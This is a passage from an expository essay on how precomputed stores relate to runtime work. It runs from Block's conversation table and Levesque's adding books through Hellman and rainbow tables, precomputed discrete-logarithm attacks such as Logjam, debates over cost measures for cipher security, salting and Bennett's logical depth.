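McDermott reaches a similar view of Block's table. A crowd of actors could prepare Aunt Bertha's replies to every possible next message, and the machine could play back the one that fits. The judge would obviously still be talking to the actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually prepare the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to them, so he would disqualify any table written this way.

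McDermott starts from a program, rather than from writers, to produce a table. The program simulates Aunt Bertha by ordinary computation, with a main loop that reads a message, updates a store of beliefs and produces a reply. Since the conversation ends after an hour, the loop runs a limited number of times, and a compiler can write it out as a long sequence with no loop. The compiler can then split each stage into separate cases for all the possible messages and work out the replies in advance. The result is an enormous nest of if-statements that is equivalent to Block's table. None of these steps changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott can find none at which it would lose whatever mental states it had. He concludes that if the simulation is intelligent, we can't simply dismiss the idea that the table is too.

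This argument about minds is not decisive, because many small steps can add up to a large change. But the computation left to do when a message arrives certainly falls, from whatever the simulation needs to almost nothing, while the replies stay the same.

Block would deny that the table's origin matters. He notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing is so elementary. In that case, no thinking would have happened anywhere. McDermott points out that if tables may simply exist, we can equally imagine one that contains a proof or refutation of every mathematical conjecture of reasonable length. Such a table is like the advice for the halting problem, which meets the definition of advice although nobody could supply it.

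Block also suggests that a machine can do a lot of runtime computation without being intelligent. His example is a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. According to Shieber, Block later said that this kind of claim went too far.

These cases differ in whether any reasoning happens at runtime and whether any happened earlier, although the behaviour is equally capable in all of them:

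| Case | Reasoning at runtime | Reasoning beforehand | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of Aunt Bertha | Yes | Designing the program | Sensible for an hour |
| The same simulation turned into a table | Almost none | Designing the program and computing every reply | The same |
| Table written by Block's team | Almost none | Thinking of every reply | Equally sensible |
| Table produced by accident | Almost none | None | Equally sensible |

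A runtime cap limits only the second column. It would stop the simulation but allow all three tables, so we can't tell from a system's compliance with a cap how capable its behaviour is or how much reasoning went into it.

### What a possible store has to contain

The tables in these examples could not exist, so the practical question is what a store of realistic size could contain. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque studies this with a much simpler task than conversation. A person who can't add sits in a room with a book, receives twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return their sum.

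Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to choose the chapter, the second to choose the section, and so on until they reach the sum. This takes twenty steps, but the book needs 10^200 entries. Storing only some of them doesn't help, because even with 10^20 entries, the chance that a random list is in the book is 1 in 10^180.

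Book B is a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sums of single digits, and four procedures:

- The first looks up the sum of two digits in the table.
- The second uses three such lookups to add a digit to a three-digit number.
- The third uses the second twenty times to add up a column of digits, starting from whatever was carried over.
- The fourth works through the ten columns from right to left, writes down a digit for each, and carries the rest.

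That makes 3 × 20 × 10 = 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. Levesque claims that someone who memorizes Book B has really learned to add, even if they never realize it. He is arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives fluent replies by following a rulebook. Levesque argues that even the adding room's behaviour is too complex to produce without the right mental qualities. Whether or not that is true of conversation, the example shows how a small set of general rules can replace an impossibly long list of answers.

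The same thing happens when we try to shrink Block's table. A program can save the judge's name in a memory cell and insert it where needed, instead of having separate branches for Pradeep, Michio and everyone else. McDermott forbids such devices in the thought experiment, because a table with enough of them is no longer a table. Block hoped that a modest number of conversation trees and a set of tricks might match an ordinary person. McDermott replies that reducing the table to a feasible size would require solving the usual research problems of AI, such as how to represent knowledge and follow a topic.

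Aaronson treats the size of the table as a question for complexity theory. A finite table could carry on the conversation, so the task is computable, and nobody can use computability theory to show that machines will never manage it. A sceptic could still speculate that every program that passes the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this, and anyone who thinks the brain is an efficient computer has reason to doubt it. Some language models that fit on a single disk drive can now hold long conversations about almost anything, which is another reason for doubt.

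Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with speculating instead that an efficient program exists but takes exponential computation to *find*. All the difficulty would then lie in the offline phase, and a cap on the finished program would not cover any of it.

Pruss (2024) proposes adding a memory limit to the Turing test, so that the machine's memory is within an order of magnitude of a human's. Such a limit would rule out Block's table, but passing the test still wouldn't show that a machine does all its own reasoning at runtime. Book B, for example, is tiny, but its reader follows procedures that somebody else worked out.

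Any store that could physically exist has far too few bits to list a separate answer for each of 10^1,800 conversations. If a system still responds sensibly to most of them, it must produce nearly all its replies by applying stored rules to stored pieces. Its store must therefore be compressed, with general methods as well as answers, as Book B holds a rule for carrying and a hundred sums.

Using a method takes steps, so a cap has some effect here. A limit of 100 lookups would stop the reader of Book B long before the last column. But a table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would let the reader add the list with a few dozen lookups. The table would have 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009.

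## Trading memory for time after precomputation

A precomputed store can hold only part of the work instead of a complete table of answers. Cryptographers have worked out fairly precisely how much such a store helps with one problem, function inversion. A function f assigns one of N possible outputs to each of N possible inputs. Someone picks an input x and reveals only y = f(x). The task is to find x, or any other input with the same output.

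In a typical case, x is a password and f(x) is its hash, a scrambled version that a website stores. A thief who steals the hashes has to find passwords that produce them. In another case, x is the secret key of a cipher and f(x) is the encryption of a fixed, known message with that key. In both cases, f(x) is quick to compute from x, and N is the number of possible passwords or keys.

The standard model assumes that an algorithm can learn about f only by evaluating it at inputs of its choice, so T counts evaluations. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan point out in *The Function-Inversion Problem* (2019) that, without a store, the algorithm can only guess inputs, and T guesses succeed with probability about T/N. If the offline phase instead evaluates f at all N inputs and stores the results sorted by output, one lookup inverts any y, but the store needs N entries.

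Storing half of this table is a poor compromise, because the online phase still has to search N/2 inputs if x is in the other half. In 1980 Martin Hellman found a method that makes both S and T much smaller than N.

### Hellman's chains

The idea is easiest to see when f is a permutation, meaning that no two inputs share an output. If we apply f repeatedly from any starting value, we eventually return to that value, so all N values lie on closed loops. The x we want is the value just before y on its loop. We could reach it by applying f repeatedly from y, but that could take N steps.

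To shorten the search, the offline phase marks every t-th value on each loop and stores a pointer from each marked value back to the previous one. Online, we walk forwards from y to the next marked value, jump back to the marked value before it, and walk forwards again until we reach the value whose output is y. The time T is about t steps and the storage S is about N/t pointers, so ST is about N. With N = 2^30, roughly a billion, S and T can both be 2^15, or 32,768.

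Most functions are not permutations, and repeated application doesn't produce such tidy loops. Hellman's method uses many short chains instead. The offline phase builds a table in three steps:

1. Pick m starting values at random.
2. From each one, apply f t times to produce a chain.
3. Save the first and last value of each chain, sorted by the last value, and discard everything in between.

The online phase checks whether y is a saved endpoint. If not, it applies f to y and checks the result, repeating this up to t times. If x lies on a chain, y is the next value on it, so these steps lead to the chain's endpoint. The online phase then recomputes the chain from its saved start until it reaches the value that f maps to y.

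However, chains can merge. Suppose one chain of 1,024 steps reaches some value at step 100 and another reaches the same value at step 700. They follow the same path from there, so the second chain's last 324 steps cover nothing new. Merging also causes false alarms. The walk from y can run into a chain that doesn't contain x, and the online phase then recomputes that chain without finding x.

A table with m chains of length t contains up to mt values. Each step of a new chain hits one of them with probability about mt/N, so the chance of a merge over t steps is about mt²/N. Once mt² reaches about N, further chains mostly repeat values the table already covers. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, estimate that merging reduces coverage by only a small constant factor up to that size and by much more beyond it. At that size, though, a table covers only a fraction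 1/t of all inputs.

Hellman therefore used many small tables, each with a slightly different function. Bernstein and Lange illustrate this with the AES cipher. Their function encrypts a fixed message with key k and then flips bits of the result in a pattern given by the number 7. Each of the other tables uses a different number in place of 7. Chains from different tables can still reach the same value, but they do not merge, because the next step takes them to different values. The bit flips are easy to undo, so any of the tables can lead to the key.

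### The trade-off curve

With mt² = N, covering most inputs takes about t tables, since each covers about mt of the N inputs. The costs follow directly:

- The store holds m entries for each of t tables, so S = mt.
- The online phase walks t steps in each of t tables, so T = t².
- The offline phase computes t tables of m chains with t steps each, so P = mt² = N.

Multiplying these out gives Hellman's trade-off:

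> TS² = t² × (mt)² = (mt²)² = N²

Doubling the memory thus cuts the online time by a factor of four. Here S counts table entries. Theorists usually count bits, which multiplies S by about log N, and they ignore logarithmic factors in statements like this one.

For N = 2^30, we can choose 2^10 tables with 2^10 chains of length 2^10:

| Method | Offline steps | Stored entries | Online steps |
|---|---|---|---|
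| Search | None | None | Up to 2^30 |
| Hellman's tables | 2^30 | 2^20 | 2^20 |
| Full table | 2^30 | 2^30 | One lookup |

Each entry in Hellman's tables consists of two 30-bit values, so the tables take about 8 megabytes in total, compared with 4 gigabytes for the full table. Even if no chains merged, overlaps between tables would limit coverage to about 63% of inputs, and merging lowers this somewhat. Adding tables raises coverage but increases memory and time in proportion to the number of tables.

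The offline phase does as much work as one complete search. A search finds x after N/2 steps on average, so the tables reduce the total work only from around the third question. No cleverer offline phase could avoid this, because evaluating f at only 1% of the inputs gives no information about which of the others leads to y.

In 2003 Philippe Oechslin introduced rainbow tables, a variant that changes the function at every step of a chain instead of from table to table. Two chains then merge only if they reach the same value at the same step, so one big table can replace t small ones. *Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) tested a rainbow table on functions based on AES, with N just under 2^30. The table had 1,048,576 chains of length 1,024. It inverted 74.5% of the targets and needed 317,961 evaluations on average, counting failed attempts. The same number of random guesses would succeed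 about 0.03% of the time.

Attackers have used rainbow tables to break GSM encryption, which older mobile phones use, and in January 2026 the security company Mandiant released tables that recover the 56-bit keys of an outdated login protocol. The usual defence for passwords is a salt, a random value that the website mixes into each hash and stores next to it. Each salt defines a different function f, so it needs its own table. Salting doesn't make any single password harder to guess, but it reduces Q, the number of questions an attacker can answer with one table, to about one.

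### Functions that are far from random

Hellman's analysis assumes that f behaves like a random function. Naor and Sieradzki describe a simple function that breaks the method by sending half of all inputs to a single output, w, and mapping the rest at random. In a rainbow table, about half of the chains land on w at any given step, and those chains merge.

In 1991 Amos Fiat and Moni Naor found a way to handle every function. Their method stores the most common outputs in a separate list, with one input for each, and lets the chains skip them. This gives the trade-off TS³ = N³. If S and T are equal, both are N^(3/4), instead of N^(2/3) for random functions. For N = 2^30, S and T are then each about 6 million instead of 1 million.

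The exponent comes from the collision probability q, the chance that two random inputs have the same output. For methods based on chains, TS² is about N³q. A random function has q ≈ 2/N, so TS² is about N² up to a constant factor, as in Hellman's method. For an arbitrary function, listing about S common outputs leaves only outputs that each come from at most about N/S inputs. The remaining collision probability is then at most about 1/S, so TS² is about N³/S.

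The list takes up memory, which is a problem when S is small. *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion* (Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, 2023) moved the list to the online phase. Both phases use the same random sequence of inputs, so the online phase can recompute the list whenever a question arrives, and the list's length is limited by T instead of S. This gives T²S² = N³, which is better than Fiat and Naor's result whenever T is larger than S. With N = 2^30 and S = 2^18, for example, the older formula gives 2^36 online steps, more than a plain search, and the new one gives 2^27. When S is much smaller than the square root of N, no known method for arbitrary functions is substantially better than searching.

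### How much better could a method be?

Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that every method needs ST to be at least about N, with S measured in bits and no limit on the offline work. The proof relies on the fact that a random permutation cannot be compressed. If a store of S bits and T evaluations were enough to invert the permutation, we could leave about N/T entries out of its full description. A reader with the store could recover them by running the online phase, which reads only T entries per inversion. A store much shorter than the omitted entries would therefore compress the permutation, so S must be at least about N/T.

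For permutations, the method with loops and pointers achieves this bound. For random functions, Hellman's method is far from Yao's bound. When S and T are equal, the bound allows N^(1/2), but the method needs N^(2/3). For AES with 128-bit keys, these values are 2^64 and 2^86. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan consider 2^86 far beyond any realistic attacker, whereas an attack with 2^64 would leave an uncomfortably small margin.

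They also explain that Yao's bound has hardly moved because any substantial improvement would imply new lower bounds on the size of certain circuits, which researchers have failed to prove since the 1970s. It is therefore hard to prove that a small store of precomputed data is useless, for the same reason that it is hard to prove that NP has no small circuits.

Two results from 2026 improve the methods themselves. Naor and Sieradzki's prism tables speed up the online phase of rainbow tables, which spends most of its time on wrong guesses. The step at which y appears in a chain is unknown, so the online phase has to try every position, and it normally follows each wrong guess to the end of the chain before rejecting it. A prism table adds about log N checkpoints along the chains, each with a Bloom filter, a compact record of which values belong to a set. The filter always accepts a value that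 is on one of the chains at that step and rejects other values at least half of the time, so on average a wrong guess is rejected at about the second checkpoint it reaches.

A filter needs about two bits per chain, so log N filters take about as much memory as the saved start and end values. This cuts the online time by a factor of about log N, giving TS² = N²/log N. Except for very short online times, this is the first improvement in the growth rate of Hellman's trade-off since 1980. In the test with N near 2^30, prism tables needed 113,793 evaluations instead of 317,961, with the same memory and almost the same success rate. The gain rose from a factor of 1.9 at N = 2^20 to almost 3 at 2^32.

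*Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) settles the case of very short online times. If T is at most about log N/log log N, which is around six for N = 2^30 if we ignore constants, a store of about N/T entries is enough to invert any function. This matches Yao's bound. The chains never merge, because at each step the offline phase picks, from several continuations, one that leads to a value no chain has covered yet. Recording these choices takes around log log N bits for every possible output, which fits in the store only when the store is nearly as big as the full table anyway.

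*Function Inversion Reporting* (2026) gives a method for a harder version of the problem, finding all the inputs with a given output instead of just one. The method has the same trade-off as Fiat and Naor's.

The main gap is still open. If we again ignore constants, dividing N² by log N lowers both S and T by a factor of about five for 128-bit keys. Reaching Yao's bound would require a factor of about four million. Naor and Sieradzki ask whether the recent faster-than-exponential algorithms for satisfiability problems could help close this gap.

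### Discrete logarithms on a shared curve

In the model so far, f has no structure that an algorithm could use. Public-key cryptography relies on functions with structure, and precomputation helps there in other ways. One such function uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The standard curve P-256 has about 2^256 points, and all its users share the same base point G. A user's secret key is a number k, and the public key is K = kG, the sum of k copies of G. Recovering k from K means computing a discrete logarithm.

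The standard attack without a store looks for collisions. It starts walks from points of the form aG + bK, with random numbers a and b. At each step, the current point determines which of about twenty fixed multiples of G to add. If two walks meet, the attacker has two different expressions for the same point and can solve for k. As with shared birthdays in a group of people, a meeting becomes likely after about the square root of N steps, or 2^128. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* quotes Victor Shoup's matching theorem that a method using only the group's addition rule, and no store, succeeds with probability at most about T²/N.

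Bernstein and Lange compute most of the steps in an offline phase, before K is known. The offline walks start at known multiples of G. Each walk stops at a point whose coordinate ends in a certain number of zeros, and the offline phase stores that endpoint along with its multiple of G. With about 2^85 walks of about 2^85 steps each, the offline phase covers about 2^170 points. Once K is known, an online walk starts from a point that depends on K. Each of its steps has a chance of about 2^170/2^256, or 2^−86, of hitting a point on one of the earlier walks, so it has a good chance of hitting one within about 2^86 steps. It then follows the earlier walk to a stored endpoint, which reveals k.

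Merging spoils Hellman's tables, but this method depends on it. After the offline phase, an attack takes about 2^86 operations instead of 2^128. More generally, such methods achieve ST² ≈ N, and theorists have proved that no method using only the addition rule can do better.

The saving also depends on choosing each step based on the results of earlier ones. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds* proves that if an algorithm has to fix all its operations before it sees K, even unlimited offline work doesn't reduce the online time below about the square root of N, unless the store is larger than that. An attacker who runs all the online steps in parallel to save time would therefore lose the benefit of a small store.

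Nobody is going to carry out this attack. The offline phase takes about 2^42 times as much computation as breaking one key directly, so the attack would save work over breaking keys one at a time only if the attacker had trillions of targets. Bernstein and Lange presented the attack as evidence in a dispute over how to define security, and they told users not to worry about it.

The 2^128 figure for a direct attack dates from 2013 and may no longer be right. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cook's *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (2026) repeats speculation that a new algorithm can break 256-bit curves in about 2^85 steps. If that is correct, an attacker with no precomputed data could do roughly what Bernstein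 and Lange needed 2^170 offline steps to achieve. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), written a day earlier, found no public paper that explained what was happening to the curve.

### One prime, many servers

The older form of Diffie–Hellman key exchange uses ordinary numbers instead of points on a curve. The two computers agree on a prime p and a number g. Each picks a secret exponent a and sends the remainder of g^a after division by p. An eavesdropper who can compute discrete logarithms modulo p can recover the exponent and read the conversation.

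Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that many websites were vulnerable to an attack they called Logjam. About 8% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains still accepted 512-bit primes, a leftover from American export rules of the 1990s. Modern browsers did not request such short primes, but an attacker between browser and server could trick the two into using one.

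The attack relies on the fact that logarithms turn products into sums, so a few stored logarithms can help with every target as long as p and g stay the same. Take p = 101 and g = 2, and store the logarithms of 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are 1, 69, 24 and 9. The logarithm of 3 is 69, for example, because 2^69 leaves remainder 3 after division by 101. If the target is 42, which is 2 × 3 × 7, its logarithm is 1 + 69 + 9 = 79. A target such as 53 has no small prime factors, but multiplying it by g gives 106, which leaves remainder 5. The logarithm of 53 is therefore 24 − 1 = 23.

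The number field sieve, which Adrian and colleagues used, is a much more elaborate version of this. Its first three stages, which depend only on p, are choosing a suitable polynomial, collecting millions of relations between numbers with small prime factors, and solving a system of about two million linear equations to get the logarithms of many small elements. Only the last stage, the descent, uses the target, expressing it in terms of elements whose logarithms are already stored.

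For each 512-bit prime, the first three stages took about a week and 89,000 core-hours, or roughly ten years on a single core, and left a database of about 2.5 gigabytes. A 36-core machine then computed individual logarithms in a median time of 70 seconds, or 0.7 core-hours. The researchers had deliberately collected more relations than they needed. This took extra offline work and produced a larger database, but it made the online descent faster.

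The week of precomputation could be used against many servers because they shared the same prime. A single prime that came with the Apache web server accounted for 82% of the vulnerable popular sites, and a second prime for another 10%. Two precomputations were enough to attack connections to more than 7% of the HTTPS sites among the top million domains. RSA, another public-key system, normally uses a different modulus for each key, so factoring one modulus does not help with the next. Factoring a single 512-bit RSA modulus would have taken about eight days on the 36-core machine.

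Sharing a prime does no harm if nobody can complete the offline phase, but it makes a much larger offline computation worthwhile. Adrian and colleagues estimated that precomputation for a 1,024-bit prime would take about 45 million core-years, and each logarithm after that about 30 core-days. Nobody would do that much work to read one conversation. However, precomputation for a single prime would have let a government eavesdrop on 18% of popular HTTPS sites, and precomputation for a second would have let it eavesdrop on 66% of a common type of virtual private network.

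### Limits on time and memory together

In the model where algorithms can only evaluate the function, a limit on T alone does not guarantee that the function is hard to invert. A full precomputed table inverts every output with a single lookup, however large N is.

Limiting S and T together does give a guarantee. Yao's bound concerns methods that succeed reliably, but Yevgeniy Dodis and colleagues, building on earlier work, extended it to methods that succeed only occasionally. For a random function and a random input, a method with S bits of memory and T evaluations succeeds with probability at most about ST/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. If ST is much smaller than N, the method therefore fails on most instances, no matter how much offline work went into the store. For example, with N = 2^128, a terabyte of memory and 2^60 evaluations, the bound is 2^−25, or about one in 33 million.

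The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so builders can still store the answers to questions they expect, as with conversations. A terabyte can hold more than 30 billion answers.

The guarantee also depends on f having no structure that a method could exploit. For discrete logarithms, methods that use only the group's multiplication rule succeed with probability at most about ST²/N. If this bound applied to Logjam, an attack with a 2.5-gigabyte store and a minute of computing on 36 cores would succeed with probability below 2^−380. The attack worked because the number field sieve uses the way whole numbers factor into primes, which the bound does not cover. Nobody has proved that AES, or any other function in practical use, is free of exploitable structure.

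## Cost measures that register stored work

Cryptographers ran into the problem of stored work in the 1990s, when they tried to define exactly what makes a cipher secure. They called a cipher secure if no algorithm within some cost limit breaks it with more than a small probability. In 1994 Mihir Bellare, Joe Kilian and Phillip Rogaway measured the cost in steps alone.

Bernstein and Lange describe a program of nested if-statements that contains the first 2^k digits of π. It finds the nth digit by testing the k bits of n, which takes k + 1 steps in total. In the same way, a program exists that finds any secret key on the elliptic curve P-256 in 258 steps. Nobody could build it, but the 1994 security definition limited only the number of steps, so by that definition nothing with a fixed key length was secure.

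In 2000 Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway added the length of the program to its running time. This rules out complete tables but not smaller ones. With Hellman's tables, the time and length of an attack on a 128-bit AES key add up to only about 2^86, because the definition ignores the 2^128 steps needed to compute the tables. By this measure AES fell far short of its supposed security level of 2^128, although no real attacker had gained anything.

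Another attack stores only a 24-byte (192-bit) string s. It appends s to two blocks of cipher output, hashes the result and looks at a single bit of the hash. For almost any s, that bit is 1 very slightly more or less often for AES than for random data. Bernstein and Lange estimate that for some choices of s the difference is at least 2^−61, whereas guessing a single key gives an advantage of only about 2^−128. Finding such a string by known methods would require trying about 2^189 candidates and computing 2^128 hashes for each.

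Bernstein and Lange argue that underestimating an attacker's work can make users less secure, because users have limited resources and can put them in the wrong place. This answers a possible defense of the definition, that it is cautious because an underestimate only leads people to choose longer keys. The signature system DSA has two size parameters, which protect against different attacks. If precomputation took no work, a user who can just manage 3,072 and 256 bits would do better with about 2,705 and 330 bits. Against attackers who have to do the precomputation, this change makes the user less secure.

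### Four ways to repair the definition

Bernstein and Lange analyse four changes to the definition. The simplest is to count the gates in a circuit instead of the steps of a program. An isolated lookup in a big table then takes many gates, but Hellman's method can do its lookups in large batches. The attacker computes a batch of values, sorts them together with the table entries, and finds the matches in one pass. Sorting needs only slightly more gates than there are items, so the attack on AES still takes about 2^86 gates.

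Area–time cost is the area of a chip multiplied by the time it runs. Memory takes up area, and so do the wires that carry data across the chip. Hardware designers have used this measure for decades, and Richard Brent and H. T. Kung defined it formally in 1981.

Hellman's attack on a 128-bit key uses about 2^43 tables with 2^43 entries each, which take up an area of about 2^86. A chip that works on all the tables at once needs about 2^43 steps, so the area–time cost is again roughly 2^128. The same area could hold about 2^86 small key-testing circuits, which would try all 2^128 keys in about the same time without stored data.

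On P-256, a single walk that uses 2^85 stored endpoints takes about 2^86 steps, during which nearly the whole store is idle. Its area–time product, the number of stored endpoints times the number of steps, is about 2^171, much more than the standard attack's 2^128. Storing fewer endpoints, Z, and running Z walks in parallel for L steps each lowers this product. The offline walks have covered about ZL points and the online walks visit another ZL, so an online walk is likely to meet an offline one when (ZL)^2 reaches 2^256. The area–time product, ZL, is then 2^128, the same as without a store.

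Attacking many keys together still saves work by this measure, but precomputation doesn't save any more. For RSA, Bernstein and Lange found that precomputation even increases the work the attack takes.

Measurements of real computers support including communication in a cost measure. In theory, sorting n items takes about n log n operations but has an area–time cost of about n^1.5. The most efficient sorting systems on record in 2013 sorted 43,700 items per joule when sorting 10^10 items and 9,700 per joule when sorting 10^12, so the energy per item rose by a factor of 4.5. It would have risen by a factor of 1.2 if energy were proportional to the operation count, and by a factor of 10 if it were proportional to area–time cost.

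However, some stores still have a benefit when measured by area–time cost. The seven-piece chess tables take up 18.4 terabytes. If a processor core needs no more room than a million bits of memory, which is a generous assumption, about 150 million cores would fit in the same space. In the hundredth of a second that a few lookups might take, those cores could run roughly 4 × 10^15 cycles, but computing the tables took around 10^19. Processors can replace memory in a key search because each key is quick to test, whereas the value of a chess position depends on a long chain of other positions.

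The measure also depends only on how much data is stored, so keeping 18.4 terabytes of random bits would count the same as keeping the chess tables.

Constructivity, the third repair, counts an attack algorithm A only if some small algorithm B can print A at a limited cost. B must be small because a large B could contain a copy of A. Its cost must be limited because a few lines of code can describe Hellman's tables but take about 2^128 steps to run. An ordinary key-search chip passes the test because it repeats one simple circuit billions of times, so a small program can print the design quickly. The 24-byte string fails because nobody knows a small program that would find it in a reasonable time.

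Constructivity closes a gap left by area–time cost, under which precomputation still helps attacks on a single 128-bit key that succeed with probability below about 2^−32. The attack with the string is one of these.

One could object that people working together have already written many gigabytes of software, so it is unclear why real attacks should have to come from a small program. Bernstein and Lange answer that a small program could simulate a world in which intelligent life evolves and looks for attacks. They acknowledge that such a simulation might be too slow to meet the cost limit. Their answer is therefore a conjecture about how much computation it takes to simulate intelligence, and the size limit remains somewhat arbitrary.

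The last repair, uniformity, requires one attack algorithm to work for a whole family of systems, such as RSA with keys of every length. A large enough family defeats precomputation, but the definition doesn't cover the particular systems people use. One could invent 2^128 variants of AES and define the security of the whole family, but cryptanalysts would have little reason to study them. Bernstein and Lange therefore recommend area–time cost together with constructivity, and reject gate counts and uniformity.

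### Algorithms that exist but that nobody knows

The dispute began with Bellare's proof that if there is a fast attack on NMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a hash function h, there is also a fast attack on h. In February 2012 Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes objected that the proof gives no fast way to turn an attack on NMAC into one on h. People might therefore find a good attack on NMAC without finding one on h. A few weeks later they added that every 128-bit h has a fast attack that nobody will ever find, with a success probability of about 2^−64. The existence of such an attack was enough to refute Bellare's assumption about h.

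In *Another look at non-uniformity* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes call it "unnatural and undesirable" to use nonuniform attackers in proofs meant to guide practice. In a 2012 conference talk, *Non-uniformity*, Koblitz presents their work as vindicating Alan Turing's idea of an algorithm, which is uniform.

Many theorists disagree. In *Random Oracles and Non-Uniformity*, Coretti, Dodis and colleagues (2019) point out that a determined attacker knows the key length in advance and can prepare for it. Their other reason is technical and concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that such proofs remain safe when several are run in a row, cryptographers have to allow attackers with advice or resort to awkward workarounds. Coretti and colleagues describe the debate between theorists and practitioners as "rather heated".

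*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) had already proposed a way to reason about algorithms that exist but that nobody knows. A hash function such as SHA-256 condenses a message of any length to 256 bits. There are more messages than hashes, so some messages must share a hash, which is called a collision. A short program that prints a collision must therefore exist too. Calling the function collision-resistant means that nobody can write that program down.

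Rogaway's solution is to prove theorems that give an explicit method for turning a known attack on the protocol into a collision-finder, instead of theorems that only show a collision-finder exists if an attack exists. For example, many signature schemes sign the hash of a message instead of the message itself. Suppose a forger produces a valid signature on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as one the owner has already signed, the forger has found a collision. Otherwise, the forger has broken the underlying method for signing hashes.

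Bernstein and Lange object that it is hard to say what counts as an explicit recipe. A proof could list every pair among 2^256 + 1 different inputs and give, for each pair, a program that prints it. At least one of the programs prints a collision in SHA-256, so the proof explicitly contains a collision-finder, even though nobody can tell which program it is. Limiting the length of the proof doesn't help, because there is also a short proof that contains only a colliding pair, and nobody knows that proof either. The recipe therefore has to appear in the theorem itself, but this requirement excludes some standard proofs, which generate a series of algorithms.

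For the older hash function SHA-1, such ignorance ended in 2017, when researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google published a collision after a computation equivalent to about 2^63 evaluations of the function. Anyone can now print that collision in a few steps, though the function has not changed.

### Making every question new

Salting, which mixes a random value into each password hash, changes the problem rather than how we measure the work needed to solve it. An attacker sees the salt only when the data leaks, after the offline phase.

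In 2017 Dodis, Guo and Katz, in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, proved how much this helps. They model the hash function as a random oracle, a function with completely random values that anyone can query. Let K be the number of possible salts and N the number of possible passwords. The offline phase may examine the whole function, with no limit on computation, and store S bits about it. The online phase then receives a random salt and the hash of a random password, and makes T queries. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it finds the password with probability at most

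> ST/(KN) + T/N

The term T/N is the success rate of plain guessing. The other term is the most that the store can add to that rate, and it is smaller than T/N when the number of salts exceeds the number of bits in the store.

Suppose an attacker has a terabyte of storage (about 2^43 bits) and can make 2^20 online queries to find one of 2^40 possible passwords. Guessing alone would give the attacker about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Without a salt, a terabyte of Hellman's tables would find most passwords within a few hundred hash evaluations. With a 64-bit salt, the stored data would add at most about 2^−41 to the probability of success.

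A result by Coretti and colleagues shows where the bound comes from. For tasks like this one, where the attacker must produce a particular answer, S bits of arbitrary information help at most about twice as much as being able to fix the function's values at around ST inputs in advance. There are KN combinations of salt and password, so a random combination is among those inputs with probability about ST/(KN).

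For collisions, Dodis and colleagues obtain a bound of about S/K + T^2/M, where M is the number of possible hashes. An attacker can reach this bound by storing collisions for about S of the salts and searching from scratch if the actual salt is not among them.

Coretti and colleagues prove that salting works for practically any use of a random oracle, provided that the salt is long enough and included in every call. Salting is less effective if the salt is included only at the beginning. Many hash functions process a message block by block and update an internal state after each block. If the salt only sets the initial state, an attacker with a precomputed store can find collisions in a function with m-bit output with a complexity of about 2^(m/3), instead of 2^(m/2). For 256 bits, that is about 2^85 instead of 2^128. The attacker hashes fixed blocks from the salted state until they reach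 a state already processed in the offline phase.

The salt also has to protect schemes that combine a hash function with other hard problems. Proofs about attackers with advice were difficult for these schemes, because nobody knew how to simulate the random function efficiently once the attacker had stored information about it. Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed how to do this in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*.

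In 1996 Bobby Fischer introduced a chess variant in which the players draw one of 960 starting positions at random, which makes most memorized openings useless. The games still lead to ordinary endgames, so the seven-piece endgame tables still work. Randomization makes stored work useless only if it changes the part of the problem that the stored work covers, and whoever poses the problem must be free to randomize it.

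### Logical depth

Constructivity limits how long a small program may take to print an attack. In 1988 Charles Bennett had used a similar idea to measure the work contained in any string of bits. Bennett called the measure logical depth:

The logical depth of a string x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and cannot be compressed by s bits or more.

The condition on compression excludes programs that just contain the finished result of a long computation. At most about one in 2^s randomly generated programs can be compressed by s bits. If a string is deep at level 100, the probability that a fast random program would produce it is therefore around 2^−100.

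A million zeros are shallow because a very short program prints them quickly. A million random bits are also shallow. The program that prints them must contain them and cannot be compressed, but it only copies them.

A program that contains the chess tables can print them quickly, but the program is highly compressible because the rules of chess are enough to generate the tables. The definition therefore excludes this program for any s well below the size of the tables. As far as anyone knows, the remaining programs have to do something like the original analysis, so the depth is around 10^19 steps.

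Bennett also proved a slow growth law. Take any string x and two significance levels, s1 and a higher one, s2. Generate a program by coin tosses and run it on x. Up to constants, the probability is at most 2^−(s2 − s1) that

> depth of the output at level s2 > depth of x at level s1 + running time of the program.

If the levels are 100 bits apart, a fast program has practically no chance of turning shallow data into something deep. Most exceptions are programs that already contain deep data, so the program's text has to count as part of the store.

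The law does not prevent a fast computation from reading from a store that is already deep. Copying the chess tables takes only about as many steps as they have bits, and the copy is as deep as the original. If a system limited to T steps produces a long output that is much deeper than T, its store or its program was almost certainly deep before the system started.

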